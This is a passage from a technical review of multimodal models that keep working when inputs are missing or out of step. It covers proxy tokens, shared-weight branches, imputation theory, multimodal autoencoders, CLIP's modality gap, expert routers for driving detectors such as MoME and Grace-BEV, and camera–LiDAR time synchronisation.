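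*HeMIS* (2016) pools features more simply. It encodes each available MRI scan separately, then passes the mean and variance of the features across scans to a network that outlines the tumour or lesion. The variance measures how much the features differ between scans, not how uncertain each encoder is, and it is uninformative when only one scan remains. *Hetero-Modal Variational Encoder-Decoder for Joint Modality Completion and Segmentation* (2019) shows that averaging the features is equivalent to its own product-of-experts method when every encoder has the same fixed variance. It produced better outlines than *HeMIS* by letting the variances differ, sampling from the distribution and also reconstructing the missing scans.

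*Hetero-modal learning and corruption-resistant hetero-modal inference for joint segmentation* (2026) still uses pooling, at every resolution of a network that outlines stroke lesions. It compares this with filling missing scans with zeros, which leaves the network's first layers to handle an extreme change in their input. Scans that cover only part of the brain are harder to handle. *Flexible Multi-Stack Super-Resolution of Clinical Brain MRI Using Hetero-Orientation Variational Encoding* (2026) points out that these methods treat each scan as either present or absent.

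### Proxy tokens

Recent designs often start from large encoders that already work well on one modality. *Robust Multimodal Learning via Cross-Modal Proxy Tokens* (Reza, Patil and colleagues, 2025) uses two of them, such as one for images and one for text. Each is a transformer, which splits its input into tokens and adds a class token to summarize the whole input. Reza and colleagues add a proxy token, which reads the same input but estimates the *other* modality's class token.

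With both modalities present, the model adds the two class tokens and classifies the sum. If the text is missing, it adds the image's class token and the image encoder's proxy for the text. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + 0.2\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is the squared difference between each proxy and the class token it stands for. Training also uses modality dropout, so the classifier practises with proxies. The original encoders stay frozen, and only small adapters and the classifier change, which for image and text means 0.27 million of 195.5 million parameters.

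Reza and colleagues tested the method on MM-IMDb, a set of film posters and plot summaries labelled by genre, and on UPMC Food-101, which pairs photographs of 101 kinds of food with text from web pages. For the results in the table, the same share of each modality was available in training and testing. MM-IMDb scores are F1 averaged over genres and Food-101 scores are accuracy, both in percent.

| Available inputs | MM-IMDb, best earlier method | MM-IMDb, proxy tokens | Food-101, best earlier method | Food-101, proxy tokens |
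|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of images, all text | 56.0 | 60.2 | 87.1 | 87.5 |
| 65% of images, 65% of text | 49.2 | 54.0 | 82.7 | 82.8 |
| All images, 30% of text | 43.2 | 52.6 | 78.8 | 80.4 |

The method's lead is clear on films but small on food. When the training data was complete but all the text was missing at inference, its accuracy on Food-101 was 75.7%, against 69.6% for the next best method. When the images were missing instead, the other method was slightly ahead, at 86.5% against 85.3%.

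Some of the larger margins are harder to interpret. On Kinetics-Sound, a set of video clips of human actions, the proxy model reached 85.8% without sound, while its closest rival reached 51.0%. But the proxy model had 172 million parameters and the rival had 22 million. Another method, about the same size as the proxy model, matched the proxy model on complete input. Much of the 35-point lead may therefore come from better encoders.

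A fairer test uses the same encoders in every model. On MM-IMDb with every image missing, the proxy model scored 32.1 points above a model with neither proxies nor modality dropout, and 11.6 points above one with only dropout. Dropout therefore accounts for about 20 of the 32 points, and the proxies add a useful 12 or so.

It is less certain that the proxies help by imitating the missing features. Without the alignment loss, a proxy token is trained only to help the classifier, not to resemble those features. Removing the loss lowered accuracy on Food-101 without text from 75.7% to 73.1%, and some non-zero weights on the loss did little better than zero (73.5% at 0.1 and 73.7% at 0.3). On AVE, a set of video clips of everyday events, removing it lowered accuracy by 0.4 points without video and 1.8 without sound. The dropout comparison used a different dataset, so we can't calculate exactly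 how much of the improvement there came from imitation, but these results suggest that some of it came from having an extra trainable token, whatever that token represents.

*Wasserstein Modality Alignment Makes Your Multimodal Transformer More Robust* directly aligns the tokens of different modalities inside one transformer. The gains are similarly modest, averaging 2.1% with missing modalities and 0.9% on standard tests.

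### One branch for every modality

Saeed, Nawaz and colleagues (2024), in *Modality Invariant Multimodal Learning to Handle Missing Modalities*, take sharing further by using the same weights for every modality. Frozen encoders first turn each image and text into a list of 768 numbers. A switch then randomly feeds one or the other to a small network, which learns to predict the class from it. At inference, the network processes each available modality separately and averages the predictions. The model has no fusion layer for a missing modality to disrupt, and if only one modality is available, it uses that modality's prediction alone.

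On Food-101, this single-branch model scored 94.6% with both inputs and 82.0% without text. A comparable network with separate branches and early fusion scored 94.5% and 76.8%. The difference without one input was much larger on VoxCeleb1, where the task is to identify a speaker from face and voice. With the face alone, the single-branch model reached 84.7% and the two-branch model 38.9%.

Saeed and colleagues attribute this robustness to knowledge the modalities share through common weights. Their results allow a simpler explanation, which is that the model may just be classifying from the image. A model trained only on the Food-101 images, using the same image encoder, scored 81.7%, 0.3 points below the single-branch model without text. The single-branch model had closed the unimodal gap but recovered almost nothing of what the text would have added, leaving a missing-modality gap of 12.6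 points.

Sharing weights can also hurt performance when one modality is scarce. When only 30% of the Food-101 images were available in both training and testing, the single-branch model scored 79.9%, compared with 86.9% for a competing model.

A learned combination of embeddings does not guarantee robustness either. *DS@GT ARC at MEDIQA-CORE-Task-1 2026* (Truong and Clark, 2026) describes a brain-tumour challenge entry that combines MRI scans, tissue slides and radiology reports through learned gates. With every input present, its average F1 was 0.801, against 0.796 for the organisers' baseline, but it fell behind the baseline when inputs were missing. The baseline used only the scans and slides. It trained a separate linear classifier on each type of input, froze both, and then learned how to weight them.

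### What a reconstruction can add

A system computes its reconstruction from the surviving inputs, so the reconstruction cannot contain anything about the answer that those inputs lack. If $g$ is the reconstruction function and $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, then

$$I\big(y;\, x_A, g(x_A)\big) = I(y;\, x_A)$$

Reconstruction can still help, because the model may be unable to use the information in the remaining inputs directly. In the earlier example with streams $y + n$ and $n$, the model subtracts the second stream from the first. When the second fails, the best estimate of $n$ is 0.8 times the first stream, since noise makes up four fifths of that stream's variance. The unchanged model subtracts this estimate and outputs 0.2 times the first stream, which is the best possible estimate of $y$ from that stream alone. Reconstruction therefore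 lowers the error from 4 to 0.8 without retraining.

Making the inferred value of $n$ realistic is the wrong goal here. A generator that draws a plausible value instead of using the average produces values with the right spread, so they look more like real data. But their randomness carries over into the prediction and doubles the error from 0.8 to 1.6, which is worse than guessing 0 every time. Averaging the predictions over many draws would bring the error back to 0.8, but it would require running the generator and the model many times.

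The average works perfectly in this example only because the model is linear. *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with the function $x_1^2 + x_2^2$. Let both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.6. If $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2$ is missing, the best estimate of $x_2$ is 0.6, and the function returns $1 + 0.36 = 1.36$. The correct average is 2, because the variance of $x_2$ around 0.6 adds another 0.64. Filling in 1 would give the right prediction even though it is a worse estimate of $x_2$. Le Morvan and colleagues show that the error is small when the function is nearly flat or the reconstruction is precise, and can be large when the function curves sharply and the missing value is very uncertain.

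They prove, however, that for almost any smooth way of filling the gaps, a sufficiently flexible learner retrained on the filled data approaches the best possible predictor as the amount of data grows, even if the gaps depend on the missing values. The proof works because the filled examples lie on a thin surface among the complete ones. If the system always replaces $x_2$ with 0, for instance, those examples lie on the line $x_2 = 0$, where complete examples almost never fall. A flexible learner can recognise the line and apply a separate rule there.

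However, that separate rule may be hard to learn. In the example, the best prediction is 2 at the filled point $(1, 0.6)$ but about 1.36 at complete points right beside it. The best function is therefore discontinuous, while ordinary neural networks compute continuous functions. Le Morvan and colleagues prove that the best function is discontinuous whenever filling in the average and applying the complete-data function is not already optimal, provided that complete inputs can occur everywhere. An availability mask removes the conflict by indicating whether a point is filled or complete.

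In simulations, the jumps did less harm than the theorem might suggest. With 50 variables, half of them missing, an ordinary network trained on ideal average values, computed from the true distribution of the data, came close to the best possible accuracy in every setting. Among methods without access to that distribution, the best trained the reconstruction and the prediction together, using the final prediction error to adjust both. Reza and colleagues' proxy tokens follow the same principle.

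In *Imputation for prediction*, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024) then measured how much predictions improve when missing values are reconstructed more accurately, using 19 real tabular datasets with 20% or 50% of the values deleted at random. More accurate methods tended to improve predictions, but the benefit was barely noticeable for the strongest predictor, the tree-based method XGBoost. The benefit also shrank when the predictor received a mask marking which values were missing. The mask itself improved predictions, even though the locations of the gaps carried no information. Random gaps are a favourable case for reconstruction, so the gains should generally be smaller when values are not missing at random.

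These results come from tables with scattered missing numbers, which is a different problem from losing a whole camera. They still suggest that a simple filler may do nearly as well as reconstruction if engineers can retrain the model on incomplete inputs and give it a mask showing what is missing. If they can't change the model, its performance depends heavily on the quality of the reconstruction.

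### Details that nobody can infer

Autoencoders face a further difficulty when they try to rebuild one modality from another. Daunhawer, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *On the Limitations of Multimodal VAEs*, studied models that encode a subset $A$ of the modalities and then reconstruct all of them, as Shi and colleagues' mixture does. They prove that the training objective always falls short of the data's true log-likelihood by at least

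$$\Delta = \sum_{A} \omega_A\, H\big(X_{\text{rest}} \mid X_A\big)$$

Here $\omega_A$ is the weight of subset $A$ in the mixture, and $H$ is the conditional entropy, the information in the hidden modalities that the visible ones do not determine. A caption about a yellow bird does not specify the leaves behind the bird, so the decoder can do no better than an average of many backgrounds. More training cannot reduce $\Delta$, which depends only on the data and the weights $\omega_A$.

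Adding modalities can make reconstruction worse. Suppose each modality has 3 bits of detail that appear nowhere else, and the mixture encodes one modality at a time. Each reconstruction then lacks 3 bits with two modalities and 6 bits with three.

Daunhawer and colleagues trained more than 400 models to check this. The mixtures scored more than 60 points worse than single-modality autoencoders on a standard measure of image quality for synthetic digits, and about 30 points worse for bird photographs. A product of experts trained only on complete inputs matched the single-modality models' image quality, but its output for one modality was less likely to agree with the others. When they shrank the digits and moved them to random positions, every method failed, and most of the images generated from other modalities contained no recognisable digit. A classifier that takes the latent numbers as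 input does not need a sharp picture, so these results are mainly evidence against reconstructing raw inputs.

Later work has eased the problem by separating shared from private information. *A tutorial on multi-view autoencoders using the multi-view-AE library* (2024) describes MMVAE+, which gives each modality its own private latent numbers and uses them only to reconstruct that modality, so the shared numbers no longer have to encode the leaves behind the bird. *Multimodal ELBO with Diffusion Decoders* (2024) replaces the usual decoders with diffusion models, which build an output in many small steps. This improves both image quality and agreement across modalities, but generating the images takes more computation. The trade-off between quality and agreement is still the subject of *Hölder++* (2026). A better decoder can fill in plausible leaves, but none of these methods recovers the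 real ones.

### Matched but apart

Many shared spaces come from contrastive training, which teaches two encoders to match pairs. The best-known example is CLIP, OpenAI's model of images and captions. For a batch of $N$ pairs with image embeddings $x_i$ and caption embeddings $y_i$, half of its loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot y_i / \tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(x_i \cdot y_j / \tau)}$$

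where $\tau$ is a temperature that controls how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. The other half matches captions to images in the same way.

It is tempting to assume that a caption can then stand in for its image. But the loss rewards each image for being closer to its own caption than to the others, not for being in the same place. Adding the same vector to every caption embedding would add the same amount to all of an image's scores, and the fraction above would not change. (CLIP also rescales every embedding to length 1, which complicates this a little.)

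In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that CLIP maps images and captions to separate regions of a sphere of radius 1, with centres 0.82 apart. They trace this partly to the starting weights. An untrained network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and two networks with different random weights have different cones. Training then keeps the images and captions apart. The distance between their centres grew from 1.19 to 1.30 when the researchers trained a model from an ordinary start, and from 0.04 to 0.75 when they rotated the captions onto the images before training.

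The cause of the gap is still disputed. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that a gap remains even in an idealised setting that removes the commonly suspected causes, and attributes it to contrastive training itself. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, including mismatched pairs, too little training, and captions that leave out much of what the image shows. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) still describes the gap as common in models of this type.

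Closing the gap after training does not reliably help. Liang and colleagues shifted the two sets of embeddings along the line between their centres and measured how well CLIP classified images. Narrowing the gap raised accuracy on satellite photographs from 54.1% to 56.5%, but on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday images, accuracy rose from 90.1% to 90.8% when they widened it. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* notes that narrowing the gap after training can lower performance on later tasks.

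None of those tests removed an input, so they do not measure how much a missing modality harms a system. A component trained only on image embeddings may fail when it receives a caption embedding from outside the region it was trained on. Saeed and colleagues, who use CLIP embeddings, avoid this by training their classifier on both image and caption embeddings. Reza and colleagues avoid it with an alignment loss that penalises the distance between a proxy and its target as well as wrong rankings.

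## The case for keeping each input usable on its own

A system can survive the loss of a sensor if one of its routes from input to answer never needed that sensor. Supporters of this approach give each modality its own path to an answer, usually keep a joint path as well, and add a component that sets how much each path counts. In general form, the output is

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{S} w_S(x)\, f_S(x_S)$$

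where $S$ is a set of modalities and $f_S$ is an expert, a part of the network that reads only the modalities in $S$. The weights $w_S$ come from a router. If the router gives a weight of zero to every expert that reads a failed modality, whatever fills the gap can't reach the answer through any expert.

In the earlier example with streams $y + n$ and $n$, the second stream alone carries no information about $y$, so no weighting of the two separate answers brings the error below 0.8, even when both streams work. A joint expert has no error when both work, which is why a joint path is worth keeping. But if the second stream fails and the router still uses the joint expert, the error is 4, so the approach depends on the router as much as on the separate paths.

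### One query through MoME

*Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to object detection for driving. Its detector, MoME, starts from a fixed set of object queries. Each query is a list of numbers that stands for a possible object and has a reference point in 3D space. A decoder refines the queries through cross-attention to the sensor features, then turns each one into a box and a class, such as "pedestrian".

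MoME has three decoders that share the same weights. One attends only to LiDAR features, one only to camera features, and one to both.

Suppose a query's reference point is 20 metres behind the car, and the LiDAR has lost its rear view. The LiDAR features form a top-down map of 180 by 180 cells, each 0.6 metres wide. The router locates the reference point on this map and in one of the six camera images, then applies cross-attention to a window of 5 by 5 LiDAR cells and 15 by 15 camera positions, which is at most 250 of the 56,400 available positions. From the result, it computes a probability for each of the three decoders and sends the query to the one with the highest. Here the LiDAR window is empty, so the camera decoder should get the query. A query in front of the car can still go to the joint decoder.

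Training has two stages. For 20 epochs (passes through the training data), every query goes through all three decoders with complete input, and the loss is the sum of their detection errors. Park and colleagues then freeze the decoders and train only the router for two more epochs. They remove the camera in a third of cases, the LiDAR in a third and nothing in the rest, and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{router}} = -\sum_i \log p_{i,t}$$

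where $p_{i,t}$ is the probability that query $i$ goes to the target decoder $t$. The target is the camera decoder if the LiDAR is missing, the LiDAR decoder if the cameras are missing, and the joint decoder otherwise. The decoders themselves never practise with missing inputs. The labels also say nothing about which decoder would have found the object, only about which sensor the training program removed.

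### Results on nuScenes

Park and colleagues tested MoME with simulated faults on nuScenes, a driving dataset recorded with six cameras and a 32-beam LiDAR. The scores below are mean average precision (mAP), which measures detection accuracy and has a maximum of 100. SparseFusion and CMT are earlier detectors that combine cameras and LiDAR.

| Input | SparseFusion | CMT | MoME |
|---|---|---|---|
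| Complete | 71.0 | 70.3 | 71.2 |
| No LiDAR | 0.0 | 38.3 | 42.5 |
| No cameras | 59.7 | 61.7 | 63.6 |
| 4 of 32 LiDAR beams | 49.8 | 54.9 | 55.0 |
| LiDAR only in the front 120° | 24.0 | 43.9 | 50.6 |
| Simulated mud on the cameras | 67.2 | 65.0 | 65.6 |

CMT is the most useful comparison because MoME takes its architecture from it. CMT has a single decoder and was trained with whole sensors removed at random, so the difference between the last two columns is roughly what separate decoders and a router add to modality dropout. The difference is 6.7 points when the LiDAR's field of view is narrow and 4.2 when the LiDAR is gone. With four beams or muddy cameras, MoME's lead is no larger than its 0.9-point lead on complete input, so those rows are not evidence of extra robustness. SparseFusion does best with muddy cameras, but it detects nothing without LiDAR.

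The benefit of routing grows as the LiDAR's view narrows. When the LiDAR covers only 60° in front of the car, MoME scores 44.0 and CMT 35.0. A separate decision for each query should help most in this case, because LiDAR data is intact for some objects and missing for others.

### Choosing between decoders

Extra decoders can do harm without a good way to choose between them. When Park and colleagues ran all three decoders on every query and kept the most confident answer, mAP on complete input fell from 70.3 to 33.4. The decoders' confidence scores weren't on a common scale, so a poor box from one could outrank a good box from another. (By the usual measure of robustness, the average score under faults divided by the score on complete input, this version looked excellent at 113%. Its average under faults was actually about 38, against 55 for CMT.)

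Running all three decoders also took 310 milliseconds per frame, compared with 270 for CMT. MoME took 274 because each query passes through only one decoder.

The router's small window was essential. A version that could attend to the whole scene scored 71.0 on complete input, almost the same as MoME, but only 25.7 with the 120° LiDAR, where MoME scored 50.6. That is also far below the 43.9 scored by CMT, which has no router.

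Zhao, Zheng and Li (2026), in *SARFusion*, found much the same with a similar three-branch detector. A single joint branch scored 70.7 on complete input, three branches without a router scored 52.4, and adding the router brought the score back to 70.8. Training the branches first gave a score of 71.1, compared with 65.7 when the branches and router were trained together from the start. They suggest that an untrained router makes unstable choices, which leave some branches with too little training.

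SARFusion also gives its router a summary of the whole scene, trained to match text descriptions of the weather and lighting. This raised mAP on complete input by only 0.3. In fog, SARFusion scored 69.2, 7.8 points above the best other model in its comparison. That comparison leaves out MoME, which scored 67.9 in fog in tests by Park and colleagues. If the two fog simulations are equivalent, SARFusion's advantage over MoME, the earlier router, is 1.3 points.

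### Weighting whole sensors

A router can also adjust how much each sensor contributes instead of choosing one path. Sadeghian, Hooshyaripour and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection*, present ReliFusion, which computes a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each sensor. Contrastive training first teaches it to place intact pairs of LiDAR and camera data close together and corrupted pairs far apart. The scores $C_L$ and $C_C$ then scale two cross-attention terms:

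$$F = C_L\, \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_C K_L^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V_L + C_C\, \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_L K_C^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V_C$$

ReliFusion can give a failing sensor less weight, but its camera path still depends on the LiDAR. If the LiDAR fails, $C_L$ should drop and remove most of the first term. The second term carries the camera's values $V_C$ but takes its queries $Q_L$ from the LiDAR. An empty sweep produces queries with no information about the scene, so they can't help select the relevant camera features.

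With no LiDAR points, ReliFusion scored 24.6 mAP, and BEVFusion, a widely used detector, scored 12.4. A version of ReliFusion without its three main modules scored 5.1. Combining camera views and past frames provided most of the improvement, raising the score to 17.2. Two-way cross-attention raised it to 20.4, and the confidence scores added the last 4.2 points. These results can't be safely compared with MoME's 42.5, because the image encoders differ and Park and colleagues measured BEVFusion without LiDAR at 0.2 or less, rather than 12.4.

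Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, start from a less obvious way that camera features can depend on LiDAR. Many detectors place image features on a bird's-eye-view (BEV) map, which requires estimating how far away each part of the image is. If the detector uses LiDAR to guide that step, losing the LiDAR also ruins the camera features, even though the cameras still work.

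Their system, Grace-BEV, keeps two versions of this step. Expert A uses the LiDAR and expert B uses only the images. A small router takes the average and maximum of the LiDAR features over the whole map, computes a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and mixes the two results:

$$F_{\text{img}} = \alpha F_A + (1 - \alpha) F_B$$

A second gate then rescales each element of the mixed image features and the LiDAR features before one shared detection head processes them. Training begins with the cameras alone. The next phase adds the router and gate while the experts stay frozen, and the final phase trains all the components together. Both of these later phases remove the LiDAR in 25% of cases and the cameras in another 25%.

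Zhang and colleagues added this to three detectors that scored 0.0 without LiDAR. The detectors' scores without LiDAR rose to between 32.8 and 34.7, and their accuracy on complete input improved by 0.4 to 1.4 points. The change added 1.2 million parameters and, on the one detector the researchers timed, 0.05 milliseconds per frame.

The paper also reports a camera-only score of 32.6 for that detector, a BEVFusion variant, so we can calculate both gaps. The missing-modality gap is 68.3 − 32.8 = 35.5 points, while the unimodal gap is 32.6 − 32.8 = −0.2. Grace-BEV essentially matches its camera-only counterpart, and the remaining loss comes from not having LiDAR.

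A separate path was not enough to achieve this. Grace-BEV scored 5.2 without LiDAR when training never removed the LiDAR, and 4.8 when all the parts trained together from the start. Modality dropout without the new parts scored only 12.1, but that version was probably badly trained, so the comparison probably overstates Grace-BEV's advantage. Without cameras, the dropout version scored 12 points lower than the original detector, which had never been trained with cameras missing. CMT, with one decoder and modality dropout, scored 37.8 without LiDAR when Zhang and colleagues ran it, which is better than any version of Grace-BEV.

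The router's own contribution is hard to establish. Its average $\alpha$ fell from 0.81 on complete input to only about 0.49 without LiDAR, so the LiDAR-guided expert still had about half the weight. Forcing $\alpha$ to 0, which uses only expert B, gave 31.6 mAP, just 1.2 below the learned router. Fixing it at 0.5 gave 24.1. The router reads only LiDAR features, which should be the same in every frame when there are no points, so $\alpha$ should always be close to 0.49 and the learned router should score about the same as a fixed 0.5. It scored almost nine points higher, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain why.

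### Combining pretrained models

Separate paths suit models already trained on one modality. In *Lluna*, Bai, Luo and colleagues (2026) combined nine such models, usually three each for text, sound and images, without changing them. They first tested whether four ordinary ways of combining the models still helped when inputs were missing. On emotion and humour recognition, the combinations were on average 14.4 percentage points more accurate than a single model when every input was present. With two modalities missing, they were 3.1 points less accurate than the remaining model alone, even though its input had not changed. On the medical tasks, they were less accurate than the single model even with complete input.

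Lluna's answer is to add two predictions together:

$$\hat{y} = g_{\text{priv}}(p_1, \dots, p_N) + \tanh(s)\, g_{\text{com}}(z)$$

Each $p_i$ contains the features of one pretrained model after they pass through a small trainable adapter. The private predictor $g_{\text{priv}}$ takes these features directly as input. In the common branch, the models exchange information over a graph, with stronger links between models whose predictions agreed on the training data. This produces a summary $z$, which $g_{\text{com}}$ uses to compute a correction. The learned number $s$ sets the size of the correction.

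During training, Bai and colleagues remove modalities one at a time, for example dropping video from an input of text, sound and video, then dropping sound. An extra loss term pulls the direction of $z$ after each removal towards its direction before the removal. This term applies only to the common branch, so the private predictor's output can still change as modalities are removed.

The name "private" is slightly misleading, because $g_{\text{priv}}$ can combine modalities. It reads the features of all the models side by side, with zeros for missing ones and an availability mask, and relies on training with missing inputs to handle the zeros. It is still more important than the common branch, since removing it worsened results by 6.5% on average, compared with 4.0% for removing the common branch. In predicting which patients with mild cognitive impairment would develop dementia, balanced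 accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) fell from 84.2% to 65.6% without the private predictor.

With incomplete inputs, Lluna beat the strongest of 20 other methods on each of eight datasets, by an average of 4.26% in relative terms. Some of that lead comes from training on missing inputs. On WorldSense, a set of questions about videos, Lluna led by 8.7%, but by only 3.6% over rivals that had also trained that way. Accuracy there was only 33.9% on questions with three or four options, so a large relative gain can amount to only a few percentage points.

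Separate paths may make a model worse at combining inputs, as Lluna's results with complete inputs illustrate. Daily-Omni asks four-option questions about videos, many of which require matching sounds to what is on screen. With both sound and video, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a single large model that processes sound, video and text together, answered 55.9% correctly, while Lluna answered 36.3%. With only one of the two, they averaged 36.7% and 37.3% respectively. Lluna was no more accurate with both inputs than with either alone.

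The same reversal appeared on CMU-MOSI, the sentiment dataset, where Qwen's average error was lower than Lluna's with complete input (0.59 against 0.78) and slightly higher with missing inputs (1.00 against 0.97). These comparisons don't isolate the effect of combining inputs early, because Qwen had already learned to reason about sound and video, whereas Lluna learned to combine its models from 836 Daily-Omni questions. Lluna also takes a lot of compute to run. It has few trainable parameters (1.3 million in one test), but the nine frozen models that most tasks use have about 7.4 billion.

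### Detecting the fault

Bai and colleagues give Lluna a list of the missing inputs. *SimMLM* (2025), which had the best average rank among the methods compared with Lluna, also uses such a list. It has one expert per modality and sets a missing modality's expert score to $-\infty$ before the softmax, which makes that expert's weight exactly zero. Without a list, the router has to infer the fault from the data.

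MoME's router does this well when a sensor disappears completely. It sent 92% of queries to the camera decoder when the LiDAR was gone and all of them to the LiDAR decoder when the cameras were gone. With LiDAR in only the front 120°, it sent 38% to the joint decoder, close to the third of the circle that the LiDAR still covered. But its routing changed much less when the data was degraded. With mud on the cameras, 81% of queries still went to the joint decoder, and in fog 99% did, compared with 94% in clean conditions. That may be the right choice when both sensors still provide useful data, but it means routing can't explain much of MoME's performance in fog.

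The router failed in one of Park and colleagues' tests. With a single LiDAR beam left, MoME scored 30.5, 12 points less than with no LiDAR at all. The camera decoder doesn't read the LiDAR, so sending every query to it should have given about 42.5 in both cases. The router probably learned to use the joint decoder whenever there were LiDAR points, because the LiDAR was either complete or absent in training.

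Other routers also shift only part of their weight when an input is damaged. When *InstMoE* (2026) masked 80% of the sound, the weight on its audio experts fell from 31.4% to 14.7%. In *Bridging Multimodal Fusion and Expert Routing via Spectral Reliability Descriptors* (2026), replacing one modality with zeros moved about 62% of the weight to an expert meant for recovery. However, the fusion step moved towards averaging the surviving features with the zeros, which halves their strength. *M3F-UAV* (2026), a model for sensing drones, instead has a separate fault detector that removes a modality's features before fusion if it classifies the modality as failed.

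A change in a model's routing does not prove that its answers improved. Hussamuddin and Fayyaz (2026), in *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts*, studied an emotion recogniser with seven experts whose router relied on the equivalent of 1.88 of them. Adding cross-attention between modalities raised this to 3.25 and made the routing differ between emotions, but there was no detectable difference in accuracy over six training runs of each version.

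Frozen and delayed data are even harder for a router to detect. Grace-BEV's router uses only the average and maximum of the LiDAR features, and a sweep that is three frames old has normal values for both. Zhang and colleagues found that Grace-BEV still beat the original BEVFusion at delays of one to three frames. If the system was adapting to the delay, the second gate is the more likely cause, since it uses data from both sensors and could respond to a mismatch between them.

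## The case for synchronising inputs before they reach the model

A router cannot easily detect old data from its content, but the system that delivers the data can record when each sensor captured it. Real-time systems engineers, who design computers that must meet deadlines, therefore want to control timing before the data reaches the model. They specify the largest allowable time gap between inputs, work out the largest gap that the hardware and software can produce, and check the timing while the system runs.

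Testing alone can't establish the largest possible time difference between paired inputs. Autoware, an open-source driving system, pairs camera and LiDAR data using a component of ROS. In *Worst Case Time Disparity Analysis of Message Sync*, Li (2022) points out that ROS published little about how the component chooses its pairs. Most developers treated it as a black box and tested whether the pairs were close enough in time. Because tests cover only some of the system's possible behaviours, Li derived an upper bound on the time difference within any set of samples the component can output.

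Delays can also come from ordinary scheduling. In *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2*, Casini, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe how the default ROS 2 scheduler collects the jobs that are ready, runs each to completion, and only then looks for new ones. It takes at most one job of each kind per round, so if two images arrive during a slow round, the next round handles only one of them.

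A model's output may not show that its inputs are out of sync. In some of the driving scenes Finkenzeller and colleagues tested, detection improved again as the delay grew, because by then another car had reached the same spot. The detectors combined the image of one car with the LiDAR points of another, and the result counted as a correct detection.

### Clocks and triggers

*The Matter of Time* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes four years of building synchronisation systems for commercial robots and driverless vehicles. It reduces the task to making the sensors capture the scene at the same time and giving every sample a precise timestamp.

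How precise depends on the task. Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each produce a box around the same car, which has length $\ell$ and moves at speed $v$. If the captures are $\Delta t$ apart, the boxes are offset by $v\,\Delta t$. Their overlap, divided by the total area they cover, is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\ell - v\,\Delta t}{\ell + v\,\Delta t}$$

An IoU of at least 0.5 allows an offset of a third of the car's length. For a car 4.09 metres long, that corresponds to a timing error of 68 ms at 20 metres per second and 34 ms at 40. Estimating a vehicle's own movement is much more sensitive to timing errors. When Liu and colleagues combined a camera with an inertial sensor that was 40 ms out of step, the position error reached 10 metres.

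The devices first need a common clock. Liu and colleagues initially used the Network Time Protocol, but its software caused variations of up to 20 ms between sensors, and they needed less than 1 ms. The Precision Time Protocol (PTP) reduced the variation to around 0.1 ms. In its basic form, a master clock sends a message at $t_1$, which reaches the other device at $t_2$ by that device's clock. The device replies at $t_3$, and the master receives the reply at $t_4$. The estimated clock offset is

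$$\frac{(t_2 - t_1) - (t_4 - t_3)}{2}$$

If the device's clock is 5 ms fast and each message takes 1 ms, the two differences are 6 ms and −4 ms. The formula gives 5 ms because the equal travel times cancel.

The next step is to trigger the sensors from that clock. Software triggers pass through different drivers and arrive after different delays, so Liu and colleagues send electrical pulses directly to the cameras and inertial sensors. A rotating LiDAR can't be triggered for each sample, as *Advanced Mapping Robot and High-Resolution Dataset* (2020) notes. It can only start in sync with the other sensors and then run at a compatible rate. The synchronisation board in *ShanghaiTech Mapping Robot is All You Need* (2024) can connect up to 130 sensors and broadcasts its clock over PTP to the robot's computers.

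Each sample should get its timestamp as close to the sensor as possible, before variable software delays accumulate. In *BotanicGarden* (2023), a robot navigation dataset, each image's timestamp is the time of the trigger pulse plus half the exposure time. If a message has no timestamp, ROS 2 can substitute the current time, but the documentation for its *message_filters package* advises against this because the delays are unpredictable.

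Producing synchronised data from the start requires extra hardware, often custom circuit boards. *Simultaneous Triggering and Synchronization of Sensors and Onboard Computers* (2025) presents a system built from readily available parts and argues that this early synchronisation greatly simplifies all later processing.

### Pairing a 30 Hz camera with a 10 Hz LiDAR

Sensors that run at different rates need pairing even when their clocks are perfect. The software keeps recent samples from each stream in a buffer. For image $i$, captured at $t_C^{(i)}$, the nearest LiDAR sweep is

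$$j^\star = \arg\min_k \big|\,t_C^{(i)} - t_L^{(k)}\,\big|$$

and the system accepts the pair only if the difference is within a tolerance $\tau$.

Suppose a 30 Hz camera captures images at 0, 33, 67, 100 and 133 ms, and a 10 Hz LiDAR has sweeps stamped 20, 120 and 220 ms. The sweep at 20 ms is closest to the image at 33 ms, 13 ms later. The pattern repeats every 100 ms, so the system produces ten pairs a second and leaves twenty images unused.

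If no image is lost, the nearest image is at most half a camera period, or about 17 ms, from a sweep, so a tolerance of 17 ms accepts every pair. Reducing the tolerance to 10 ms would not improve the alignment. The samples would still be 13 ms apart, so the system would reject every pair and the model would receive nothing.

If the image at 33 ms is lost, the nearest remaining one is at 0 ms, 20 ms before the sweep. With a tolerance of 17 ms, this sweep is skipped and the model waits another 100 ms for its next pair, whereas a tolerance of 25 ms accepts the older image. A very loose tolerance would allow serious timing errors. In a hardware test in *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2026), both sensors ran at about 10 Hz with a tolerance of 100 ms, so a pair could be almost a whole frame out of step and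 still pass.

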